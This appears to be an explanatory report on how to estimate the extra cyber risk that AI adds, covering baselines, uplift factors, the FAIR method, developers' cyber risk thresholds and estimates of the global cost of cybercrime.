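# Measuring How Much AI Adds to Cyber Risk

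## What AI adds to cyber risk, and what cybersecurity can compare it with

Cyber risk is the harm that people and organisations can expect from attacks on their computer systems, such as stolen data, halted production, ransom payments and cleanup costs. These attacks were common and expensive before AI could help with them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, cite an estimate that puts the damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now do part of an attacker's work, including writing deceptive emails, looking for flaws in software and producing code that exploits those flaws. Measuring AI's contribution means estimating how much more harm occurs than if attackers did not have these systems.

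A demonstration that an AI system can exploit a software flaw does not show how much the system adds to cyber risk. Suppose a new model turns a known flaw in web server software into a working attack within an hour. Attackers may already have had a free tool that does the same, and most people who run the software may have installed the fix months ago. A criminal who gets in still has to find something valuable, steal it unnoticed and turn it into money, and the model may not help with any of those steps.

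In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) examined the automated search for software flaws. Attackers had long had fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until it breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing whether a break-in would work. The researchers judged that AI models with freely downloadable weights added little risk beyond those tools. Their judgment applies only to the models of early 2024, but their method of comparing AI with existing tools is still useful.

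### Hazard, risk and the difference AI makes

A hazard is a source of possible harm. A capability is something an AI system can do, such as exploiting a flaw of a given difficulty. A dangerous capability is one kind of hazard. Risk also includes how often harm follows and how severe it is. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) criticize AI developers' safety policies for conflating these concepts, because the policies tie stronger safeguards to capability thresholds that don't account for who attacks, whom they attack or how the harm occurs.

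Baseline risk is the expected harm from cyberattacks in a stated comparison scenario, such as one in which attackers get no useful help from AI. Expected harm is the average harm across possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Marginal risk is the expected harm with the AI system available, minus the baseline risk. Uplift is how much AI improves an attacker's results on a stated measure, such as hours of work, share of attempts that succeed, or number of victims. Analysts can express uplift as a difference or a ratio.

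Researchers use "marginal risk" in different ways, which causes some confusion. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) uses the term for threats that AI introduces or amplifies beyond traditional attack methods. This produces a list of threats but doesn't measure how much risk AI adds. Kapoor and colleagues mean the additional risk relative to a reference point, which might be web search or a model available only through its developer's interface. Murray and colleagues calculate a sum of money in their cyber models, on the strong assumption that every attacker in the scenario uses AI fully and without the developer's safeguards in the way. If the rest of the model is right, the resulting figure should be towards the high end of what AI could add at a given level of capability.

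Kapoor and colleagues also set out six steps for the analysis, adapted from threat modelling in computer security. The analyst first names the threat and the people behind it, then describes the risk that exists without the technology under study, and then the defences that exist without it. The next three steps are to present the evidence on what AI adds, assess how easily defenders could respond, and state the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of AI misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete.

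Absolute and relative changes can rank the same threats in opposite orders. Suppose email fraud costs a region's firms $2 million a year, while sabotage of its water plants has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million in damage, an expected cost of $100,000 a year. AI then increases the cost of fraud by half and multiplies the expected cost of sabotage by five. Sabotage has grown more by ratio, 5 against 1.5, but fraud has grown more in dollars, by $1 million a year against $400,000. Both measures are valid, but a ratio cannot be converted into an amount of harm without a baseline, and Murray and colleagues report most of their results as ratios.

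### Four numbers multiplied together

They build each of their models on one formula:

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The quantities on the right are the risk factors, with attempts counted per year. The email fraud above might come from 100 attackers who each make 20 attempts a year, with 2% of attempts succeeding and each success costing the victim $50,000. That makes 2,000 attempts, 40 successes and $2 million in losses a year.

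Suppose AI draws in 20 more attackers and raises the success rate to 2.5%. There are now 2,400 attempts and 60 successes, and the harm is $3 million. Volume uplift is the ratio of attempts with AI to attempts without it, here 1.2. Efficacy uplift is the same ratio for the chance of success, here 1.25. Their product is 1.5, so the harm rises by half. Modest gains on several factors compound, so a 25% increase in each of the four factors would multiply the harm by about 2.4.

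The third kind, target uplift, is the ability to attack larger or better defended victims. Murray and colleagues found no simple equation for it and instead compared pairs of scenarios, such as the same attack on a small and a large company. In the formula, target uplift mainly raises the damage per success, and it can lower the success rate. Suppose the fraudsters above moved to large firms, where only 0.5% of attempts succeed but each success costs $1 million. Their success rate would fall to a quarter of its old value. Someone who tracked only success rates would conclude that the attackers had become less capable, even though the harm per attempt had risen from $1,000 to $5,000.

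Multiplying the factors also ignores some dependence between them, since an attack that works more often attracts more people to try it. Murray and colleagues say in the methodology paper that they leave this link out to keep the computation manageable. The omission matters more for AI than for most changes in cybercrime, because a tool that makes an attack easier could plausibly change the first three factors at once.

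### FAIR

Security managers had a closely related formula well before language models. Factor Analysis of Information Risk, or FAIR, is a method for expressing an organisation's cyber risk in money. The Open Group, the industry consortium that maintains FAIR, defines risk in *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1* as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". FAIR splits risk into those two parts, then splits the frequency of losses into the frequency of attacks and the chance that an attack succeeds. An attack on a web server is a threat event even if it fails, and it becomes a loss event if the hacker gets in and does damage.

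| Factor in the formula | FAIR's term | Uplift that mainly changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers × attempts per attacker | Threat event frequency | Volume |
| Chance of success | Vulnerability | Efficacy |
| Damage per success | Loss magnitude | Target |

In FAIR, "vulnerability" means the probability that a threat event becomes a loss event, not a flaw in software as it does elsewhere in cybersecurity. The Open Group gives two ways to estimate it. One is to divide the number of loss events by the number of threat events. The other is to compare the attackers' capability with the strength of the defence and estimate how often the attackers are stronger. Capability and strength are both rated on a percentile scale, so a password policy at the 80th percentile should hold off 80% of the attackers in the population.

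If AI improves every attacker by the same amount, no attacker's percentile on that scale changes, but the defence's percentile falls. A policy that stopped 80% of attackers may now stop 60%, even though the policy is the same. An analyst who reuses last year's figures for defences would miss the whole effect.

FAIR also breaks the frequency of attacks down further. According to The Open Group, whether a person who could attack does so depends on how much they expect to gain, how much effort they expect it to take and how likely they think they are to be caught. AI most obviously affects the effort, so this is where the method can account for easier attacks leading to more attackers.

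The companion standard, The Open Group's *Risk Analysis (O-RA), Version 2.0.1*, distinguishes two kinds of low risk that AI could raise. A low risk is "unstable" when losses are rare only because attacks are rare, with no control in place that would stop one. It is "fragile" when attacks are frequent and a single control stops them all. Losses could rise abruptly, with no warning in earlier loss records, if an AI system brought new attackers to the unstable case or learned to defeat the one control in the fragile case.

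FAIR counts losses to the owner of the asset, not to society as a whole. If thieves steal card data from a payment processor and use it against the processor's customers, the customers' losses enter the calculation only when they become losses to the processor, through lawsuits or the cost of credit monitoring. An estimate of what AI adds for everyone has to count the customers' losses too. It also can't simply add up the improvements that individual firms report. The Open Group observes that many attackers are opportunists who drift towards easier targets, so a firm that hardens its systems may divert some of its attackers to other firms.

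### Sorting the attacks, the attackers and the defenders

The chance of success in the formula covers a chain of events, which cybersecurity has standard terms for. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, sorts that behaviour into tactics, which are aims such as initial access or lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others), and techniques, which are ways to achieve those aims, such as phishing to gain initial access. The version that Murray and colleagues used in 2025 had 14 tactics. An older scheme, Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, has fewer stages, and *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* groups the ATT&CK steps into seven of them. Murray and colleagues preferred ATT&CK, which is more detailed, because it can describe both a beginner's short attack and a state's long one.

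For each scenario, they keep the tactics the attack cannot succeed without, estimate each one's probability of success given that the previous one succeeded, and multiply the probabilities. This shows why a single impressive capability is hard to interpret. An attack with five necessary steps, each with a 60% chance of success, succeeds about 8% of the time. An AI system that made one step certain would raise that to 13%. If one of the five steps instead had a 5% chance, because almost nobody has the skill for it, the attack would succeed 0.6% of the time. An AI system that raised that step to 60% would make the attack twelve times as likely to succeed. How much a capability matters therefore depends on how hard the step was without it, which cannot be measured by testing the AI system alone.

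The multiplication is a simplification. Real attackers repeat steps, take them out of order and sometimes only partly succeed, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models treat each step as either a success or a failure. The catalogues were also incomplete in 2023, because MITRE's separate catalogue for AI, ATLAS, covered attacks on AI models, and there was no common catalogue of attacks that people carry out with AI against other targets. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed what AI policy could borrow from cybersecurity, recommended building one.

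The research institute RAND grades cyber operations on a five-step scale of operational capacity. OC1 covers amateur attempts by hobbyists, and OC5 covers the top-priority operations of the states most capable in this field. Murray and colleagues adapt the scale to grade attackers, defining an OC3 attacker as one who carries out operations up to OC3 and no higher. Their nine scenarios range from email fraud by OC1 attackers, through ransomware at OC3 and sabotage of infrastructure at OC4, to espionage at OC5. Grading attackers this way makes it possible to ask whether AI mostly helps beginners or those who were already good, which would have different consequences for the number of attackers and the damage each can do.

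Defenders can be graded too, by a maturity level that rates how developed an organisation's security practice is, typically from improvised at the bottom to routine, measured and regularly revised at the top. The level roughly indicates which victims an improved attacker could newly reach, but it has two weaknesses as an input to the formula. The Open Group warns against ordinal scales in general because the distance between grades is unknown, so a move from level 2 to level 3 does not correspond to any particular fall in the chance of a breach. A single grade also combines defences that act on different factors. Firewalls reduce how often attackers reach a system, patches reduce the chance that they succeed, and backups limit the damage afterwards.

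### Records, and the curve they can fill in

Several kinds of records can help put numbers on cyber risk. Government agencies and police forces publish counts of reported incidents, security companies publish what they see on their customers' networks, and journalists reconstruct the larger cases. Murray and colleagues used all of these sources for their baselines. Insurers also hold claims records, which are useful because someone checked each loss before paying it, but they cover only firms that bought a policy and only the losses that the policy includes.

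Each of these sources has predictable gaps. Attackers rarely publicise their failures, so the number of attempts needed to calculate a success rate is mostly guesswork. Victims keep quiet to protect their reputations, and they cannot report break-ins they never noticed. There are few figures on how often a particular step of an attack succeeds for a given type of attacker and defender. The Open Group says that many organisations still do not measure their losses, and that those that do often count only the easy items, such as staff hours and replaced equipment.

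Because the inputs are uncertain, FAIR analysts enter a range for each one and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from those ranges and calculates the resulting losses. Analysts can plot the results as a loss exceedance curve, which gives the chance that a year's losses will exceed any given amount. For example, if losses exceed $1 million in one of every ten simulated years, the curve is at 10% for $1 million.

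The curve distinguishes between risks that have the same average. The water-plant sabotage had an expected cost of $100,000 a year, and so would a petty fraud that cost exactly $100,000 every year. At $5 million, the curve is at zero for the fraud and 1% for the sabotage. If the fivefold rise comes from more frequent attacks, that 1% becomes 5%, and a water company or its insurer would care about that change more than the extra $400,000 in the average. Most losses from information systems are small and a few are enormous, so much of the important information is at the right-hand end of the curve.

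A simulation does not automatically produce such a curve. Murray and colleagues want their method to support claims of the form "an X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage", but the spread in their simulations comes from experts' uncertainty about average values and leaves out random variation from year to year. They acknowledge that this probably understates the risk where losses have a long tail, and they recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

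### Why cyber comes first

Despite those gaps, cyber offers more to measure against than most of the dangers people associate with AI, because attacks are frequent. If some kind of biological attack occurs once a century on average and AI doubles the rate, the chance of seeing no attack in a given decade falls from about 90% to about 82%, so ten years without an attack would be very weak evidence either way. If a region records 10,000 network break-ins a year and AI doubles the rate, the change would be hard to miss within a year or two, provided that people keep counting in the same way. Murray and colleagues start with cyber because they think AI is already raising the risk there and because the field is well suited to quantitative analysis.

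They also ran a small test of whether the field's experts know those numbers. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a baseline model, along with the reasons given for them, and sent the model to a cybersecurity specialist for review. The specialist objected to all three. The evidence is thin, with only one reviewer and three planted errors, but it suggests that practitioners share some sense of the right values.

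Cybersecurity has this advantage only for frequent, profit-seeking crimes, which leave enough of a record for comparison. Sabotage of a power grid and espionage by a leading state are either rare or rarely discovered, so analysts studying them are not much better off than analysts in biosecurity.

This approach therefore assumes that the existing baseline is good enough to show a change. The error in the estimate of today's harm must be smaller than the effect AI might have, and so must ordinary variation. Murray and colleagues note that ransom payments and costs to victims can swing wildly from one year to the next. The baseline must also come from a time when AI gave attackers little help. The figures Murray and colleagues used mostly date from the two or three years before their 2025 models, which they consider early enough, but records from every later year include AI's effect, which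 the baseline is supposed to exclude.

Large effects are easier to test than small ones. If a model predicts ten times the baseline damage, but yearly loss figures gathered by a consistent method show no rise, Murray and colleagues would count that as significant evidence against the model. If the figures normally vary by a third from year to year, a real rise of 10% could go unnoticed.

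## Choosing the decision and the comparison

Marginal risk depends on what attackers would have without the AI system. Without a new model, attackers might have no useful AI, or they might have another company's model from last month that does nearly the same work. The estimated marginal risk of the same system can be large in the first case and very small in the second. An analyst therefore has to start from the decision the estimate will inform, because a regulator, a developer about to release a model and a hospital planning its security budget can each change different things.

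### Four comparisons

A regulator considering a law on AI developers needs to compare cyber risk with and without useful AI, because the law would apply to the whole industry and could reduce the combined harm from all its systems. In the scenario without useful AI, attackers have the software, skills and hired help they had before language models, and defenders have no AI either. Analysts have to reconstruct this scenario from older records, but much besides AI has changed since then, including the defences.

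The comparison with ordinary tools and web search assumes that today's attackers lose only their AI. They still have search engines, scanners, criminal forums and free toolkits such as Metasploit. Researchers can set up this comparison in a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which reports on discussions among the large AI developers in the forum, describes controlled trials that compare people who use AI with people who use alternatives such as a search engine.

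This comparison is useful for setting an organisation's defence budget. A hospital that bases its budget on losses from 2021 and 2022, before AI gave attackers much help, needs to know how much more damage the same attackers can do with AI. The comparison also helps a developer choose which requests a model should refuse, since withholding information that any search returns prevents very little harm. Keeping the control group free of AI is getting harder, though, because search engines now display AI-written answers and programmers use AI to write hacking tools.

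A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to compare it with AI systems already available, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. If the developer holds the new model back, attackers will use the next best system they can get rather than return to the tools of 2021. The release therefore adds only the risk that the new model poses beyond that system. Kapoor and colleagues brought this kind of test to the debate over open models in 2024.

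To decide how strong a model's safeguards should be, a developer compares the harm that results from the system with and without them. The difference is the harm the safeguards prevent. Safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it and limiting access to vetted customers.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to testing a version of its model that almost never refuses, so that the result approximates what a determined attacker could get out of the model. The company then judges separately whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluating both the model and its safeguards before each move from research to internal use to wider release. A test of the unguarded version overstates the harm from the released product by the amount of harm the safeguards prevent, which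 depends on how well they resist attempts to get round them.

An illustrative example, with invented figures, shows how far apart the answers can be. Ransomware against the firms of one region would cost $21 million a year if attackers had a new AI system without safeguards. How much of that the system adds depends on the starting point:

| What attackers have otherwise | Expected harm a year | What the new system adds, without safeguards |
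|---|---|---|
| No useful AI | $10 million | $11 million (110%) |
| Today's ordinary tools and web search | $12 million | $9 million (75%) |
| AI systems already available | $20 million | $1 million (5%) |
| The new system with safeguards | $20.2 million | $0.8 million (4%) |

A comparison with no useful AI correctly shows that the system more than doubles the harm, but the developer can also correctly say that it adds 5%, because $10 million of the $11 million increase predates its release. Holding the system back would prevent $1 million in harm a year, and releasing it with safeguards would prevent $800,000 of that. A law that covers every developer could in principle affect far more, although it could not recall models that people have already downloaded. Firms must defend against the whole $21 million, whatever its source.

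The 5% depends on what "available" means, because the $20 million baseline is correct only if attackers use the AI they could get. Suppose many of them lack the hardware or skill to run an open-weight model, so the harm before the release is $16 million. A new system that anyone can use through a website, and that raises the harm to the same $21 million, then adds $5 million, or 31%. An analyst who counts a model as an alternative just because it is free to download ignores how much easier the new system is to use. Evidence on what attackers use, and at what cost, matters at least as much here as a benchmark score.

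### Ten small steps

Suppose that each of the next ten AI releases raises the region's expected harm by 5% compared with the systems available just before it. A reviewer with a limit of 10% per release would approve them all. But the increases compound, so expected harm after the tenth release is about 63% higher than before the first (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). It rises from $20 million a year to about $32.6 million, although no single release adds as much as $1.6 million.

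The releases can come from different companies. If five developers each release two models in a year, the full 63% increase happens within that year, and each developer can truthfully say that its two models added about 10%. In loss records, the increase from any single release would be indistinguishable from ordinary year-to-year variation, but a 63% rise has a good chance of showing.

Economists have the same problem with prices, and they solve it with an index that compares each month with the one before and also with a fixed base year, so that a long run of small rises stays visible. For AI, an analyst could multiply the ratios for successive releases and report the product beside the latest ratio. The errors multiply too. If each release has a measured increase of 5% that could really be anything from 2% to 8%, and the errors are all in the same direction, the total increase after ten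 releases could be anything from 22% to 116%. The analyst therefore needs to compare the latest release directly with the base from time to time.

The arithmetic also assumes that each release adds to what came before. If ten models all help with the same step of an attack, and attackers already manage that step nearly every time, the tenth model adds almost nothing. Defenders may improve between releases too. Ten real increases of 5% compound to 63%, but the number of releases alone is not enough to predict that total.

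### Counting from the latest model or from a fixed year

There is a good case for the incremental comparison when the decision is about one release. Holding back a model that only matches one that is free to download leaves attackers as capable as they were, and it deprives defenders of a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. Comparing against a year before AI would also mean blaming the developer for harm that earlier systems, many from other companies, had already made possible. The increment is easier to measure, too. A tester can run the old and new models through the same tasks, and an error that affects both, such as having no human defenders in the test network, partly cancels out.

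OpenAI applies some of this reasoning in its framework. When its safety advisers judge whether a release has sufficient safeguards, they consider the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, provided it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledges the change publicly, and stays more protective than the other developer.

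The last condition prevents OpenAI from making its safeguards weaker than the other company's, but if every developer adopted the same clause, they could all weaken their safeguards towards the level of the least protective developer. The condition on overall risk again depends on the choice of baseline. OpenAI's adjustment may look negligible when measured from just after the other company's release, even if the release and the adjustment together look large when measured from before the release.

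*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a University of California, Berkeley white paper by Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), objects to incremental comparisons for a similar reason. Comparing new models with earlier AI, instead of with people or tools without AI, can lead evaluators to treat each increase in potential harm as acceptable progress. Citing Alaga and Chen, the paper warns that intolerable risks can gradually come to seem normal.

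In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. They are also concerned that this could weaken standards across the industry. Neither group shows that such comparisons have had this effect, though Stelling and colleagues did find that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification.

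These criticisms and the argument for the increment can both be right, because the criticisms concern a long series of decisions and the argument concerns a single one. A developer can base a release decision on the increment and also report the total increase in risk since a fixed reference year. Regulators can then act on the total even when every individual release has passed its review.

OpenAI's framework already uses fixed references. OpenAI tracks a type of capability only if the harm would be "net new", meaning that people could not cause it with existing tools and without frontier AI. It gives tools "available as of 2021" as an example. The threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons also uses 2021, and the one for AI that speeds up AI research uses 2024, but the cyber thresholds have no reference year.

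A fixed year is awkward to apply to hacking. Most laboratory methods from 2021 still work, but a hacking toolkit from 2021 doesn't cover any software flaw found since, and would do badly against up-to-date systems. If the control group had to use the old toolkit, it would fail for reasons unrelated to AI, and the uplift would look too large. A fairer test would give the control group current tools without AI, and use the fixed year only for the loss records.

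### What developers compare their models with

A developer's choice of comparison should be visible in the capability thresholds of its safety policy. METR, a research group that tests AI models, surveyed such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that twelve companies had published one, and that nine of the policies contained capability thresholds. Several of the cyber thresholds mention zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about.

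The Frontier Model Forum collected its members' cyber thresholds as they stood in January 2026. For five of the companies they come down to this:

| Developer | Who gets help | To do what | Beyond which alternative | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Not stated | Automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Not stated | None |
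| OpenAI, Critical | Little or no human involvement | Find and exploit zero-days in many hardened critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Not stated | None |
| Anthropic | Not stated | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Not stated | None |
| Google DeepMind | Not stated | Carry out high-impact attacks that cause additional harm at severe scale | Not stated | None |
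| Meta | Not stated | Break into well-protected company networks, exploit zero-days before defenders fix them, or run long scams at scale | The cost of black-market services | One month of expert work, for zero-days |
| Amazon | A moderately skilled attacker | Find new, valuable flaws and automate their exploitation | Other publicly available research or tools | None |

Developers revise these policies often. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so its row describes an earlier version. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework too, but the company was still using the Critical rating in November.

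Amazon is the only one of the five that names both the person who gets help and the alternative to that help. But the alternative it names, "publicly available research or tools", could include open-weight AI models. If so, the baseline rises as better open models are released. Otherwise, Amazon's comparison is close to the one with ordinary tools.

Meta's details, which Jackson and colleagues reproduce, have a less obvious version of this problem. Meta describes zero-days that would take human expert teams a month or more to find, and attacks that cost significantly less than hiring someone on the black market. If criminals pass on the savings from AI to their customers, black-market prices fall, and attacks using a new model have to cost even less to meet the description. Experts who use AI also need less time to find the same zero-days. Meta could fix both comparisons by stating a year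 for the prices and saying which tools the experts have.

According to METR, Google DeepMind's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons counts harm additional to a baseline without generative AI. The wording that the Frontier Model Forum gives for the cyber threshold also refers to "additional expected harm" but does not state a baseline. A reader might assume that the same baseline applies. The choice matters because a model that reaches the threshold when compared with no generative AI could fall well short of it when compared with AI that is already available.

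Jackson and colleagues say that most developers compare new models with the current state of the art, such as existing open-weight or closed models, but the threshold wordings in their paper don't establish this. Meta's policy, as METR quotes it, sets thresholds by how far AI would "uniquely enable" an attack, which could mean giving help unavailable from other AI systems or help unavailable from any source. Most of the other wordings don't name a baseline. The wordings better support Jackson and colleagues' complaint that developers leave the baseline unclear.

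OpenAI's cyber thresholds avoid the moving baseline in a different way, by describing what a model can do instead of how much it improves on something else. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level because it could find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A later model with the same abilities would also meet that description, even if it added nothing to what Astra could do.

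The drawback is that describing a model's ability does not measure its marginal risk. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that the model, released to a small group of vetted customers in November 2026, had helped OpenAI develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. OpenAI said that 588 of the flaws were previously unknown. These figures are evidence of great ability, but to estimate what the model adds, we would also need to know how many of the 588 a similar team would have found in the same time with ordinary tools, or with GPT-5.6 Cyber, OpenAI's previous model for this work.

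### "Significant", "meaningful" and "material"

Many of the thresholds depend on an adjective such as "significant". The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that "significant" uplift has no agreed meaning, so each developer uses its own judgment and outsiders cannot easily compare the results. It also finds no agreement on what counts as best practice in security, which matters for any threshold that mentions well-defended targets.

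The forum sees agreement on two central concerns: AI that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and AI that carries out whole attacks by itself. It describes the first as a reduction in the expertise, resources or time "traditionally required", which sounds like a comparison with the years before AI. Yet for collecting evidence, it recommends asking whether a model does certain difficult tasks significantly better than "other available baseline resources", which could include AI released shortly before it. A model might therefore be a significant improvement on one baseline but not the other.

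It also suggests comparing each new model with a reference model, to see whether general ability has changed enough to matter for the risk in question. Keeping the same reference for several years lets testers measure the total change since that model. If they replace it with the latest model each time, a series of small improvements could add up without ever prompting closer testing.

The estimate also depends on which attackers get help. Most developers concentrate on unskilled or moderately skilled attackers, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that their policies generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although these could do the most harm. The Forum also leaves open whether a threshold should count small gains for many beginners or one large gain for a single attacker. In the formula for expected harm, many beginners mainly add attempts, while a single stronger group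 may reach more valuable targets, so a threshold defined by one adjective cannot cover both cases.

An anonymous-looking gap in OpenAI's High threshold concerns automation.

OpenAI's threshold doesn't specify an attacker, but both parts of it require the model to automate something. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the threshold "pretty vague" and points out that AI could greatly strengthen human hackers before it automates their work. A model that made every skilled attacker three times as fast, but still needed a person at each step, might cause a lot of harm without meeting the threshold.

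Some developers have expressed their risk thresholds as numbers. Jackson and colleagues found that Magic, which builds coding models, based its threshold partly on a tenfold cut in a malicious expert's cost of finding new zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure. A 2023 version of OpenAI's framework suggested that a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key hacking tasks. OpenAI later dropped that figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

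A numerical threshold still needs a baseline. Suppose the threshold is a doubling of operators' speed, and each new model makes operators 25% faster than the one before. No model reaches the threshold when compared with its predecessor. But the third model makes operators 1.95 times as fast as they would be without AI, and the fourth makes them 2.44 times as fast, so the fourth passes the threshold.

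Jackson and colleagues also object to yes-or-no cut-offs. They would replace them with estimated probabilities of harm, an approach they try out on phishing. The Frontier Model Forum grants that thresholds based on risk measure the harm more directly, but considers them hard to apply reliably because the estimates are so uncertain. This is a reasonable defence of testing capabilities, but developers should still state the person, the task and the alternative, since they can do so without estimating any probability.

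Stelling and colleagues rated the twelve published policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The ratings involve subjective judgment and cover what companies have written down, so a company may do better or worse in practice. Low scores are unsurprising when the standards come from much older industries, but a company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so unattainable criteria are not the only reason for the low scores.

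A more complete threshold, again as an illustration, might be that people with one undergraduate course in security and a week's access to the model break into a fully patched test network at least twice as often as similar people with current tools and no AI. A laboratory could test that. Whether a doubling is too much would still depend on how many such people there are, how often they would try and how much harm each success would do.

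OpenAI has two sets of figures for the harm it wants to prevent. In the *Preparedness Framework*, severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and European law, covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The dollar figures differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Many small attacks could together cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage without any one of them causing $1 billion in losses. The percentage rise in cybercrime needed to reach that total depends on how much cybercrime already costs.

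## Estimating the total cost of cybercrime today

An extra $100 billion in damage would double the cost of cybercrime if that cost were $100 billion a year, but would raise it by only 1% if it were $10 trillion. Published estimates range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. To narrow that range, *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy, collects 27 estimates and adds a new one. It puts the total at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Outside experts commented on a draft, but the report has not been formally peer reviewed.

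Only seven of the 27 estimates came directly from their sources. The GovAI researchers calculated the other 20 from surveys, crime reports, cryptocurrency payments and other data, often using very rough assumptions.

### Where the trillions come from

The best-known figures are among the least reliable. *A Bonus-Malus Framework for Cyber Risk Insurance and Optimal Cybersecurity Provisioning* (2021) cites a forecast by Cybersecurity Ventures that cybercrime would cost $10.5 trillion a year by 2025, about a tenth of the world's economic output. A forum post, *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year*, traced a similar figure, $8 trillion for 2023, to an industry report that gives no source for it. Lukosiute and colleagues give security vendors' interest in the publicity from large numbers as a reason for suspicion. The missing method is a bigger problem, because without it nobody can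 check the figure, whatever the vendor's motives.

An estimate can be unusable even when its method is published. In 2018, RAND published three models of the global cost of cybercrime, with totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The first two leave out the probability of an attack, so they estimate what the world would lose if attackers succeeded against everything exposed. The second also treats every asset as exposed, which RAND pointed out includes cornfields. The third calculates the share of revenue each victim lost in about 900 recorded incidents and applies those shares to whole industries, as if every firm had suffered an incident bad enough to be recorded. Lukosiute and colleagues interpret all three as estimates of the most that could be lost, and note that RAND was not trying to measure actual losses.

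Crime reports, by contrast, understate losses because most victims never file one. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, mostly from people and firms in the United States. If victims report 10% of losses, and the world loses the same share of its income as the United States, the global figure is $631 billion ($16.6 billion × 10 × 3.8, the ratio of world income to US income). If they report 90%, it is $70 billion. The 10% comes from a remark by the centre's head in 2016 and has no clear basis, though Britain's National Crime Agency has a similar estimate of 14%. Victims may also be more likely to report large losses, in which case multiplying the reported total by ten would overstate total losses.

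Some of the disagreement is about what to count. Cybercrime has no agreed definition, and the US Congress passed a law in 2022 partly to fix that. Counting fraud as well as hacking can be enough to double an estimate. The FBI figure mainly covers money that went to criminals, while the RAND totals include knock-on losses at other companies.

### What the $500 billion includes

The GovAI estimate uses categories from the US National Academies of Sciences. Cyber-dependent crimes are attacks on computers, data or networks, such as ransomware. Cyber-assisted crimes are older crimes that technology makes easier, mainly fraud. The estimate includes fraud because police forces already see criminals using AI for it, and because criminals often use data stolen by hacking to defraud the people it describes. Including fraud captures much of the harm from hacking that would otherwise be missed, but it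 also makes the baseline much broader than the hacking that most developers' cyber thresholds describe.

The estimate counts money that goes to criminals, the cost of investigating and repairing the damage, and spending on prevention. It leaves out lost trade secrets, damaged reputations, loss of trust in online services, and harm to national security. Espionage counts in principle, but if a state stole a company's designs, the estimate would include only the cost of the cleanup. The researchers think the omitted costs may exceed the ones they counted.

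They also exclude lost working time from their definition, but the British survey they use for businesses includes some of it. The categories are therefore less distinct than the definitions suggest.

### From 2,180 British firms to the world

For businesses, Lukosiute and colleagues start with a 2025 British government survey of 2,180 firms, chosen at random. They multiply as follows:

| Step | Input | Running result |
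|---|---|---|
| Firms that noticed a breach or attack in the past year | 43% | |
| Share of those that suffered a bad outcome | 16% | 6.9% of firms |
| Average cost of the worst incident | £8,260 | $726 per firm surveyed |
| Cost of all incidents, relative to the worst one | × 3 | about $2,180 per firm |
| British firms with employees | 1.4 million | $3.0 billion |
| Adding the public sector | × 1.8 | $5.5 billion |
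| From Britain to the world | × 32 | $176 billion |

The GovAI researchers round the result to $200 billion and attribute about $125 billion of it to repairs and other response costs. The British government warns against extrapolating its cost figures because the margins of error are so wide. The researchers accept this, but think extrapolating is still worthwhile for finding the right order of magnitude.

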